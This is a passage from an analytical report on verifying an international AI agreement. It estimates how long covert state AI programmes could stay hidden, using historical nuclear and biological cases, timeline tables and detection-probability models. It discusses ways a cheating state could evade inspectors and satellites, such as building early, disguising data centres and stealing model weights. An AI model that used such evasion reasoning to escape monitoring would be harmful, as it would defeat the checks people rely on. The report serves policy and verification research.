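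States will want protection against inspections used as cover for spying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve access. This might make states more willing to accept inspections, but a slow judge would add to the delay. Daley wants a rapid challenge process, because inspectors who arrive after a state has trained and copied a model can provide information, but too late for it to serve as a warning. An agreement could also treat delay beyond a fixed deadline as a violation. Daley's suggested penalties begin with stricter inspections and the loss of access to the other side's markets.

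### Would AI help the searcher or the hider?

AI makes it much cheaper to search large amounts of data. Daley expects it to help analysts combine satellite images with data on power use, hiring, publications and shipments, and to find things in old records that today's systems miss. Mulligan thinks AI-controlled drones could check whether an informant works at the office they say they do. In one laboratory test, an AI system that studied people's faces distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, though Mulligan expects it to do worse in real interviews.

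AI could also make it easier to break into networks. IFP reports that AI hacking abilities are doubling roughly every five months. Today's most capable cyber operations involve about 1,000 people working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion, according to a description cited by Scher and Thiergart. They suggest that a future operation might use 100,000 AI systems that match or exceed human experts. The hider could use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses, but would have to protect its suppliers' networks as well as its own.

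The hider's advantage is greatest against human spies. Security services already use cameras to follow suspected intelligence officers, and AI can search the recordings for unusual behaviour without a large staff. It can identify someone who brushes past an officer in the street and track that person too. Because the recordings are kept, an informant who collects a hidden package a week after an officer left it may still be caught. China could probably use such surveillance more widely than the United States.

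AI also makes false evidence easy to produce. A would-be informant with no access to secrets could use a language model to invent a convincing career and a steady supply of reports. Mulligan also imagines a state that makes ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. Only one call in 11 would then be genuine, and an intelligence service might need a human source to identify the real ones.

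AI seems likely to help the searcher most with evidence that the hider can't change, such as old satellite images and chip records held abroad. It will probably help the hider more than the searcher when the evidence comes from informants or intercepted calls, at least in a closed state. A service that wants to know what a suspicious building is for often needs those sources, so better data analysis would not fully make up for losing them. The balance could also change completely while an agreement is in force. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design checks now that would still work against a state with superintelligent AI.

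## How long earlier secret programmes stayed hidden

States have kept large weapons programmes secret before, and the time rivals took to find them is the best available evidence on detection lag. The table covers seven well-documented cases, six nuclear and one biological. Each lag starts when the state began the programme or, if rivals found a single site, when it began building that site. It ends when a rival government was confident enough to act, or when the evidence would have allowed it to. If the records give only a year, the calculation uses its midpoint. Centrifuges are fast-spinning tubes that enrich uranium, raising the share of the kind that can fuel a bomb.

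| Programme and size | Start | First foreign suspicion | Firm detection | How it came out | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States (125,000 staff at its peak) | June 1942 | September 1941 | Late 1942, by the Soviet Union | Spies in Britain and a gap in physics journals | 0.5 |
| Natanz, Iran (room for about 50,000 centrifuges) | 2001 | 1990s | August 2002 | An exile group's press conference | 1 |
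| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea (2,000 centrifuges) | April 2009 | 2002 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors | 1.5 |
| Fordow, Iran (room for about 3,000 centrifuges) | 2006 | Several years before 2009 | 2009 | Western intelligence services | 3 |
| Al Kibar, Syria (one reactor) | 2001 | 2005 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | 6 |
| Uranium enrichment, Iraq (thousands of staff) | 1982 | By 1990 | Mid-1991 | A defector, then inspectors after the Gulf War | 9 |
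| Biological weapons, Soviet Union (more than 50 institutes and plants) | 1972 | By 1980 | October 1989 | A defector | 17 |

The median lag is three years, the figure for Fordow.

The American start date comes from the National Park Service, and the Soviet one from the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. IAEA reports give the construction dates for the two Iranian sites. American intelligence officials described the Syrian reactor's history at a briefing in April 2008. North Korean engineers told the physicist Siegfried Hecker, one of the visitors to Yongbyon, when they had built the plant, and he reported their account.

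### What insiders revealed

The Manhattan Project had the largest workforce of the seven nuclear and biological efforts and was the first to leak. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a postwar personnel report that puts the peak at 125,310 employees. About 17% of the staff left and had to be replaced each month, so he estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb during the war. Most of them didn't know what they were building. Harry Truman did not learn that the project existed until 13 April 1945, the day after he became president.

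The Soviet Union knew much earlier. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 1941, within days of Britain's decision to begin bomb research, an informant in the British civil service told Moscow about it. Spies at Los Alamos later supplied details of the weapon's design. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, says that most of these spies volunteered for ideological reasons. Three of them worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about each other.

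The table dates detection to late 1942 because Stalin acted then. According to the Wilson Center's note on a letter from Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, intelligence on the Anglo-American effort helped persuade Stalin to start a small Soviet programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

Germany and Japan heard rumours of the Manhattan Project but never got a spy inside it. If Germany were the rival that mattered, the project would count as a successful secret, because it produced a bomb in about three years without Germany finding it. Similarly, one government could easily detect a secret AI programme that another misses entirely.

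Western secrets were also easier to uncover than Soviet ones. OSTI notes that Britain and the United States had no spies in Moscow during the war. That weakness may help explain why the Soviet biological programme lasted so long. The Soviet Union was expanding the programme when it signed a treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories did the work under civilian cover, some of it provided by a supposed pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. Five military sites also worked on the programme.

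In April 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. FAS reports that Pasechnik described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

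Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings there. In a declassified study described by the Wilson Center, the CIA reported "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on acquiring a weapons capability, though it thought such an aim would suit Iraq's regional ambitions. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, a defector described its enrichment machines, and in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying some of them away.

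The inspectors at Tuwaitha had been close to the evidence for years but had little authority to look beyond what Iraq declared. Panda and McKeon argue more generally that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. AI inspectors with excellent instruments could fail in the same way if a government could confine them to declared buildings.

The National Academies conclude that human sources are the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material, and point out that even Iraq and North Korea have had high-level defectors. But a defector may not come forward for years. The Soviet programme employed thousands of scientists for 17 years before one of its senior people reached the West.

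### What satellites missed

Syria built its reactor in the open desert and enclosed it in a plain, box-like building. American officials said that in 2005 they had indications of a joint project between Syria and North Korea in the area, and that they later found an unusual building in satellite images. They could not tell what was inside until the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs taken there. Israel bombed the reactor that September. The political scientist Vipin Narang told MIT News that nobody had expected Syria to hide a reactor above ground and that Syria "came within weeks of the finish line".

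North Korea put its centrifuges in an existing building at Yongbyon, probably the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Satellites photographed the building repeatedly, but outside analysts did not publicly identify it as an enrichment plant before Hecker's visit. Teague and colleagues consider a similar disguise, as an ordinary industrial building, the easiest option for a hidden data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says intelligence agencies could monitor existing industrial sites that a state might secretly convert into data centres. The Yongbyon case suggests that this would be worth doing.

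The plant stayed hidden for a year and a half, but this is only a minimum because North Korea revealed it itself. Nobody knows how much longer it would otherwise have stayed secret.

Hiding a site often takes deception as well as silence. *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development*, a RAND dissertation, examines programmes that American officials suspected existed. The officials knew that the states wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far the work had got. Each state ran a deception effort that lasted years and involved thousands of people.

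### How firm is the three-year median?

With only seven cases, the median depends heavily on each one. Removing any of the three shortest lags raises it to four and a half years, and removing any of the three longest lowers it to just over two years. Removing Fordow, the middle case, raises it to a little under four years.

Fordow's start date is also disputed. Iran told the IAEA that construction began in the second half of 2007, which would reduce the median to about two years. The IAEA's satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Counting from 2002 would make the median six years.

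The median changes most when the time hidden is counted from the start of the programme rather than the start of the building. Iran began its centrifuge research in 1985, 17 years before Natanz was exposed. The CIA estimated in 2002 that North Korea had begun its centrifuge programme about two years earlier, so Hecker's visit came about ten years after the start. With these two start dates, the median is nine years.

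The shorter lags show how long a large AI site might stay hidden after construction begins. The longer lags are a better guide to AI research in a few laboratories, which needs little space or power. Barnett's figures show that many AI innovations were developed on small computers, which suggests that AI research could stay hidden for as long as Iran's centrifuge research did.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. Counting that as firm detection would shorten the Soviet lag to about 12 years but wouldn't change the median. The later date seems better, because much of the American case at the time concerned alleged toxin attacks in South-East Asia, and many scientists rejected that evidence.

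### Programmes missing from the list

The table leaves out programmes that nobody has found. If any exist, they have already stayed hidden for some time, and omitting them makes secrecy look harder than it is. If two unknown programmes had stayed hidden longer than any in the table, the true median would be six years. With four it would be nine years, and with six it would be 17.

South Africa approved work on nuclear explosives in 1974, built six bombs and dismantled them before announcing their existence in 1993. Foreign governments had been suspicious since at least 1977, when they discovered a test site in the Kalahari desert, but Narang says the United States had little concrete information about the programme. SIPRI (2020), in a technical history of the programme, calls its story unusual "because it has a beginning and an end". If a later government had kept quiet, historians might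 still be arguing about how far the work went. Adding South Africa to the table, with a lag of 19 years from approval to announcement, raises the median to four and a half years.

Narang counts 29 countries that have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 that tried to build them and ten that succeeded. He uses the term "hiders" for states that had to work in secret, without a powerful ally to protect them. Libya, Iraq and Syria were caught, and he thinks South Africa is the only hider that built a bomb.

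Probably few other states have secretly finished a bomb. They would have needed uranium or plutonium that others track, and a state usually reveals its bombs eventually, by testing them or to deter an enemy. A state with a secret biological weapon or AI model has less reason to reveal it. Programmes that succeeded without being discovered are therefore more likely for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, and AI would probably be closer to biological weapons in this respect.

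Other missing cases make secrecy look easier than it is. A government that expects discovery may never start, or may give up after a few months and leave little for historians to find. The states that go ahead are probably those that think they have a good chance of hiding the work, so their programmes may stay hidden longer than an average state's would. Intelligence services also have reason to keep some early discoveries secret, especially when a quiet threat is enough to stop the work. We can't tell from the record which of these biases is larger.

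Recent lags will also always look short, because any long ones are not over yet. The four sites that states began building after 2000 have lags of 1 to 6 years, compared with 9 and 17 for the Iraqi and Soviet programmes. Better satellites may explain part of this difference, but if a state had started a programme in 2015 that would stay hidden for 17 years, nobody would find it until 2032.

Governments have doubted their own ability to find hidden sites. A three-year study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*). Research described by Good Authority, a political science site, found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies had underestimated other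 countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. Their assessments tended to be worse for larger and more complex programmes. A large AI programme might therefore be easy to notice but hard to assess correctly.

### Where AI would be easier to hide

Nuclear work leaves traces that are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran, Kalaye Electric, before letting inspectors take samples there, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Syria cleared the ruins of Al Kibar and put up a new building, but in 2008 inspectors found uranium particles there too. Training a model leaves no comparable traces in a data centre, so once a state had removed the servers and erased the records, samples from the building would not show that anyone had trained a model there.

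Biological weapons are a better match for AI, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small quantity of bacteria can be destroyed quickly. Biopreparat's civilian cover was plausible because the Soviet Union needed medicines. AI chips have an even wider range of ordinary uses. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and a secret one could look much like any of them from outside.

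An undeclared nuclear facility is suspicious in itself, because states generally have no peaceful reason to hide one (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The same would be true of undeclared data centres under a rule like the MIRI draft's, which requires states to declare every large cluster of chips. According to Good Authority's summary, intelligence agencies were more likely to misjudge nuclear programmes that also produced energy, so a civilian use can mislead analysts even when they know about the facilities.

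Inspectors of an AI agreement would also start with less experience. The early IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though Baker finds that the states involved were all discovered or gave up before they had a bomb. After the failure in Iraq, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access. Baker finds no known major failure under this stronger system but warns that it has had few serious tests.

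According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can strengthen quickly, and thinks that with good preparation the problems would be about as manageable as the nuclear ones were. This prediction is plausible if governments begin years before they need a strict ceiling. An agreement made in a hurry might have to rely on inspections as limited as those at Tuwaitha, which missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

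### Where AI would be harder to hide

A centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year needs roughly 100 kilowatts, enough to run about 60 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 1,600 times as much. A state can put a small centrifuge plant in almost any workshop, and Iran Watch argues that small undeclared sites would make sense for Iran if it tried to build weapons after the attacks on its known sites.

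High power use does not guarantee discovery. Before 1991 Iraq mostly used electromagnetic separators to enrich uranium, and these need far more electricity than centrifuges. Underground cables carried power to its plant at Tarmiya from a substation some distance away, and foreign intelligence did not recognise the plant's purpose before the Gulf War. But analysts then had far fewer satellite images to compare, and a plant full of AI chips would also need a large cooling system.

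The materials differ as much as the power. The IAEA treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, as enough for one weapon, and one person could carry that much. The servers for 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, and almost all of the best AI chips come from a handful of factories.

Iran's record shows the value of counting equipment where it is made. The Daily Beast's *Iran's Nuclear Black Box* reports that Iran gave the IAEA data on its centrifuge production between 2003 and 2005. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, explained that such data set an upper limit on how many centrifuges Iran could have made, so inspectors could check whether it had declared them all. After Iran stopped sharing the data, the limit became less certain every year. A chip count would work the same way, and would have the same weakness if a state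 barred inspectors from its factories.

Baker found no attempt in about 50 years of IAEA safeguards to divert enough material for a bomb from a declared facility under the agency's comprehensive agreements. States that cheated built or used undeclared facilities. If AI inspectors could make declared data centres equally unattractive places to cheat, they could concentrate on missing chips and hidden sites. They are not close to that yet, because nuclear inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, but the methods for checking what chips are computing are mostly prototypes.

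Modern searchers are also faster than most of those in the table. In 2020 Iran began building a new centrifuge hall inside a mountain near Natanz. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* reports that analysts dated the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September and first described the site in December. An image-recognition program counted vehicles in 84 satellite images, and there were nine times as many at the site after three months.

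That lag of about three months is encouraging, but Iran had announced the new hall and built it beside one of the world's best-known nuclear sites, so the analysts knew where to look. James Crawford, who founded the company behind the vehicle-counting program, estimated that inspecting pictures of the whole Earth every day would take eight million people. Software can now do much of that work, though it would still need to be able to recognise a disguised data centre.

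### Why the same lag could matter more

Secret nuclear programmes were often discovered in time because they progress slowly. When the United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow in September 2009, Iran had not installed any centrifuges there, and it did not begin enriching uranium at the site until late 2011. Syria's programme was discovered just in time after six years, and Iraq still had no bomb after nine.

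A secret AI programme could work much faster. If a state needed two years to build a large data centre and between three months and a year to train a model, it would finish in two and a quarter to three years, which is about the median lag. If it already had the building and the chips, it could finish training within a year, and the Manhattan Project is the only programme in the table that was detected that quickly. Experiments, failed runs and the search for better methods would add time.

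Discovery would also be less useful after a successful training run. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it produced any plutonium. A finished AI model is a file that a state can copy and keep in several places, so bombing the data centre would stop further training but might not remove the model.

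## Whether the work could finish before it was found

How long a secret programme must stay hidden depends on what the state is trying to finish. One large training run beyond the ceiling might take a year or two. A lead that rivals could never reverse might take more than a decade, because a hidden programme would have far fewer chips than the legal laboratories.

### A timeline for one large run

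At 40% utilisation, a state would need about 144 days to repeat Grok 4's training with 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 29 days with 500,000.

Collecting the chips could take no time or several years. A state that held back chips it already owned would have them on the day the agreement began. Smugglers brought an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. A programme that got a quarter of a similar flow would need ten months to collect 100,000 and more than four years to collect 500,000.

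Preparing the site takes longest if the state starts with bare land. At Horinger, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, the first building opened 20 months after land clearing began. Converting an existing building is much quicker. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI had set up its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. A secret programme couldn't hire and buy as openly as xAI did, so eight months seems a fair guess for a similar conversion. The largest projects may also take longer in future. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that investors would rather expand in tenfold steps, checking the returns each time, than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. A government needs no investors, but it might want to see a smaller run succeed before risking a larger one.

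Experiments could take longer than the final training. If the main run occupied all the chips for three months and later training, mostly reinforcement learning, occupied them for one more, the final training would take four months. MiniMax spent about four times as much on all its research computing, including final runs, as on the final runs alone, and Z.ai spent about eight times as much. At those ratios, experiments would occupy the same chips for another 12 or 28 months. A state that only copied known methods might need just six months of experiments, though that is a guess.

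| Stage | Chips and site ready before the agreement | Chips ready, factory to convert | Nothing ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting chips | 0 months | 0 months | During construction |
| Preparing the site | 0 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| Experiments | 6 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Main run | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Later training | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 10 months | 24 months | 56 months |

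The longest timeline could shrink by a year or more if researchers began experiments on the first chips while builders finished the site. It could also grow, because 500,000 smuggled chips would probably not arrive within two years. All the measured durations come from companies that were not hiding their work, and nobody knows how much time secrecy would add.

### The monthly chance of detection

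Suppose a rival has the same chance *h* of detecting the programme in each month. Then

chance of staying hidden for *t* months = (1 − *h*)^*t*

The table applies this to the three timelines.

| Monthly chance of detection | Still hidden after 10 months | After 24 months | After 56 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 79% | 57% |
| 3% | 74% | 48% | 18% |
| 5% | 60% | 29% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% | 8% | 0.3% |

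Nobody has measured *h* for a secret AI programme. The earlier weapons programmes had a median lag of three years, which corresponds to a monthly chance of detection of about 1.9% and would give the 24-month programme a 63% chance of finishing in time. If the lag is counted from the start of research, the median is nine years, the monthly chance of detection falls to about 0.6%, and the programme's chance of finishing in time rises to 86%.

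The formula counts a discovery in the last week of training as a success for the rival, although it would be too late to do anything by then. If sanctions or sabotage took six months to stop the work, the rival would have to detect the 24-month programme by the end of month 18. With a 3% chance of detection each month, the programme would have a 58% chance of staying undetected that long.

The risk of detection would also vary from month to month. MIRI expects the first count of chips to leave little opportunity for cheating. The risk would also be high during construction, when the site has unfinished foundations, extra traffic and many temporary workers.

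Suppose the monthly chance of detection is 7% during the eight months of converting the factory and 1% during the other 16. The programme then has a 48% chance of finishing undetected, the same as with a steady 3% a month. But the state has much more to gain from building early. If it converted the factory before the agreement, its chance would rise to 85%, compared with 61% at a steady 3%. Training for longer would also add less risk. An extra year would reduce the original 48% to 42%, compared with 33% at a steady 3%.

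Building before the agreement would break no rule, and rivals would have less reason to look, though analysts could later go back to old satellite images. Research done before the agreement would help even more. If the parties signed when their best AI systems were a year from superintelligence, a state that cheated would have much less left to do than if they had signed five years earlier.

The first months of an agreement might be poorly monitored too. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Shutting them down would prevent a state from disguising training as a permitted workload, but would do little to expose a site inspectors didn't know about.

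A government also has to plan without knowing *h*. Suppose it thinks the monthly risk of detection is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The programme then has a 15% chance of staying hidden for ten years, compared with less than 3% if the risk were known to be the average, 3%. Most of that 15% comes from the possibility that the state is very good at hiding. If a programme exists and has already gone undetected for two years, there is a 73% chance that its monthly risk is the lower one, so it will probably remain hard to find.

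### Why a hidden programme might need more than a decade

A single run would probably not give a state a permanent lead, especially if legal projects were still advancing. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project therefore considers how long a covert project would take to reach superintelligence. The group regards the effects it depicts after the deal as predictions.

In the scenario, the infrastructure for monitoring the deal is in place in 2030, and unrestrained companies would reach superintelligence in about 2031. A reader of the AI Futures Project's July 2026 announcement worked out that a covert Chinese project in one branch would not outperform top human experts until about 2043, or reach superintelligence until about 2044. The reader was baffled that work that would take unrestrained companies one year could take the covert project more than ten.

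A co-author replied that computing is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. In that branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of those are used for AI research and development, so the covert project has roughly 1/200 as much computing for research as everyone else combined.

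That comparison overstates the handicap, because no single company would have all 100 million research chips. The better measure is the team member's estimate that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

*Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* estimates, as a best guess, that with a tenth of the computing for research and development, the final stretch to superintelligence would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because a project with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by searching longer for better methods. If better methods were almost impossible to find, the slowdown would be the full tenfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now.

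If the same factor applies to each further tenfold cut, then

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of how many times less computing the project has)

For a project with one-thirtieth of the computing, this gives about 14. The next table shows the result for the whole interval and the chance of staying hidden at the historical detection rate of 1.9% a month.

| Slowdown for each tenfold cut | Time to do one year's work | Chance of staying hidden that long |
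|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 years | 25% |
| 6 | 14 years | 4% |
| 8 | 22 years | 0.6% |

The middle row is close to the scenario's dates, but the match may be partly luck, because the rule was a guess about one tenfold cut and leaves out methods that leak to the covert project. Speed matters so much because detection at 1.9% a month is too slow to stop most two-year programmes but would stop nearly all 14-year ones.

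The number of chips matters just as much. The covert project in this branch has 500,000 chips, a third of the 1.5 million that the group considers the median for a well-prepared Chinese effort. If the one-thirtieth figure refers to the smaller stock, a project with 1.5 million chips would need about six years instead of 14. The published figures also aren't entirely consistent. Astral Codex Ten reports that a state using 1.5% of the world's computing would need "somewhere north of a decade", but 1.5% of 200 million chips is 3 million, six times the stock in the covert branch.

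Some evidence supports the idea that progress depends on computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Time horizons and computing both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that time horizons must grow in proportion to computing. Taken literally, their result implies that a hidden stock of chips that never grew would eventually stop producing better agents. But they describe their experimental evidence as limited, and they assume that AI could not keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips, which is the very possibility a rival would worry about.

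### What public research would give away

The same reader also objected that a covert project could use nearly everything legal projects published, and that it would start close to its goal, with access to the best methods from before the deal.

The AI Futures Project concedes part of this in its scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from fairly little data. The AI Futures Project writes that the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. The American president and Xi Jinping argue until both agree to ban the technique, but the research is public from the beginning, so a covert project would already have it by then. A critic of the scenario also points out that the deal has no procedure for settling such disputes beyond bargaining and threats, so a ban might take a long time or never come.

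The plan is meant to address this problem. It assumes that methods spread to covert projects but chips don't, so it lets legal AI improve mainly through more computing and tries to hold back better methods. Regulators would favour improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or software built for particular hardware. Companies would also have less reason to pay for discoveries they had to give away.

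Neither part of that defence looks secure. Romeo Dean, a co-author, agreed that publishing can attract researchers as well as discourage investment, and that slowing methods down would fall mostly to regulators, according to a podcast host who interviewed him. A commenter on the announcement doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The commenter imagined an American agency of 200 people, busy with other complaints, trying to judge an Indian company's vaguely written paper while other companies copied the technique.

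How soon the hidden programme could finish depends heavily on how fast better methods reach it. Suppose it has one-thirtieth of the computing that a leading laboratory had at the time of the deal, and half of its chips fail every five years. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, the programme could repeat the laboratory's largest run, in the same number of months, after about three and a half years. If they cut it by a factor of only 1.4 each year, which is roughly what MIRI's guess about removing the top 500 researchers implies, it would need about 17 years.

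A fixed ceiling makes this worse for states that comply, because a hidden project can catch up with the legal ones during the pause and then pass them. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason to finish the plan within a decade or two. It adds that better chips and methods may eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. At that point an agreement between states that distrust each other would stop working, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

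The authors think that by 2040 lie detectors and better ways of verifying AI work would make them very confident that no covert project existed. They think a project of this size would very likely be detected even without those tools, but are less sure. This is the weakest part of the case for a long pause, because it depends on detecting a covert project rather than on the project being slow, and lie detectors have not yet been shown to work outside the laboratory.

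A covert project might also copy finished models. If it could steal each new legal model, it would never be far behind, however few chips it had. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* lists two open questions: whether the parties can tell early on if they can prevent the theft of a model's parameters, and how much a cheat could learn from a legal model's answers. In the scenario, the parties become confident in their security quickly enough to resume scaling in January 2030. If they weren't confident, they could stay paused, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

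Letting legal computing grow is risky because companies could quickly switch the extra chips to making AI more capable if the deal broke down. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls these chips "dry tinder" for this reason. An agreement that limited chips instead would avoid this risk, but a hidden stock of the same size would then be a larger share of the world's computing.

### If AI does the research

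A small stock of chips might be enough if AI systems could do nearly all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether progress could then accelerate without more chips. Much depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research to date doubles.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. But further improvements also get harder to find. If the returns are above one, the extra research more than makes up for the difficulty, and each doubling comes faster than the last. If they are below one, each takes longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and the number of chips stays the same:

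| Returns to research | Time for efficiency to double ten times |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. A hidden programme with fewer chips would take longer over the first doubling, and the later doublings would take proportionally longer too. If the first took two years, all ten would take about nine years at returns of 1.5 and more than a century at 0.7. A fairly small difference in returns can therefore determine whether a hidden programme is hopeless or a serious threat.

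This calculation assumes that AI researchers are all a programme needs. Forethought also considers whether they would need fast-growing computing power to discover better methods, and whether the time it takes to train each new system would slow them down. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly argues that a rapid acceleration driven by software alone is less likely if the most important improvements show their value only in large runs. That dependence on large runs would hold back a hidden programme most, because it could carry out only a few.

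The evidence so far suggests that chips would still matter, since many improvements help only in large training runs and AI systems are still much better at engineering than at inventing methods. But neither fact rules out a sharp acceleration once AI gets better at research, and a ten-year agreement would have to hold through any advances made in that time.

### Could determined governments keep the number low enough?

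MIRI responds to the objection that states would cheat by proposing to reduce the amount of computing that escapes monitoring, rather than to stay ahead of a state that cheats. Its researcher thinks the 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents that might escape monitoring are probably too few to be a major concern, though this is hard to predict. By the AI Futures Project's rule, a programme with 10,000 chips would take about 21 times as long as one with 500,000. A project at the bottom of MIRI's range would be almost harmless for many years, but one at the top would be as large as the covert project in *AI 2040*.

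The argument assumes a great deal of political will. MIRI supposes that world leaders believe superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. It argues that they would then accept very intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars to improve any that fell short. They would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a state that refused monitoring, even at the risk of war. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint" and acknowledges that the will for it doesn't exist today.

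A treaty this strict would come into force only if governments wanted inspections to work, so it is reasonable to assess inspections on that assumption. But leaders frightened enough to sign might not stay frightened for as long as the treaty lasted. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. A hidden programme with a 1% chance of being detected each month would have only a 9% chance of going undetected for 20 years, but governments would have to keep paying for the inspections throughout.

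Close monitoring also exposes valuable secrets. Leaders as frightened as MIRI imagines might accept that, but less frightened ones would probably settle for weaker checks.

MIRI's answer also assumed that people still did most AI research. MIRI warns that verification would probably be harder if AI did more of it, and gives this as a main reason to reach an agreement soon. The assumption is already less true, since Claude now leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic.

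A small hidden project would be more valuable if everyone else stopped. In the July discussion, a reader suggested that the two powers destroy many of their chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little under Plan A, but if the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, it might improve its methods tenfold or a hundredfold during the 2030s and be within a few years of fully automating AI research by 2040.

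The reader was less afraid. They thought espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose such a project, and states that had blown up their own chip factories would then bomb it. Even an undiscovered AI would have few computers and robots to use, and building more would attract attention. But a 70% chance of discovery spread over ten years is only about 1% a month, so the reader's case, like the AI Futures Project's, depends on the project being slow.

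### A supervised project to measure the threat

If nearly everyone stopped training new models, nobody would know what a hidden programme could achieve. Some people have suggested to MIRI that an international authority should find out by running a closely supervised "shadow" project. It would use only as many chips as a covert programme might have, so its progress would show roughly how far a cheat could have got.

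MIRI's researcher has mixed feelings about this. It sometimes resembles penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computers so that it can fix the weaknesses, but it can also look like chasing "a ghost off a cliff", because the authority might build what the agreement was meant to prevent. MIRI argues that if supervised development of superintelligence were safe, governments could choose that instead of a ban. But it also sees a problem in knowing less each year about what a cheat could do, and leaves the decision to the negotiators.

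The results would be hard to interpret even if the project were safe. The authority would have to guess how many chips the cheat had, and MIRI's range spans a factor of 50. A covert team might also take risks that a supervised team would not, or find a method that the supervised team missed. If the supervised team found the method first, a spy could pass it to the covert team, so the project might speed up the programme it was meant to measure.

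A more limited version seems worth trying. The authority could give teams different numbers of chips and ask them to solve research problems that others had already solved, without training anything more capable than existing models. This would help show how much a tenfold cut in computing slows research, which most of the estimates above depend on. The teams' AI assistants would have to be trained before the answers were published, and even a good result might not hold for much more capable systems. Under Plan A, the legal laboratories would provide much of this information anyway, at least until they paused.

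## Which states could try

A secret programme would need between tens of thousands and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and very few countries have that many. A state would also need spare power, skilled people, the ability to keep a secret and a reason to cheat. Several countries have most of these but would struggle to get enough chips.

### Who has the chips

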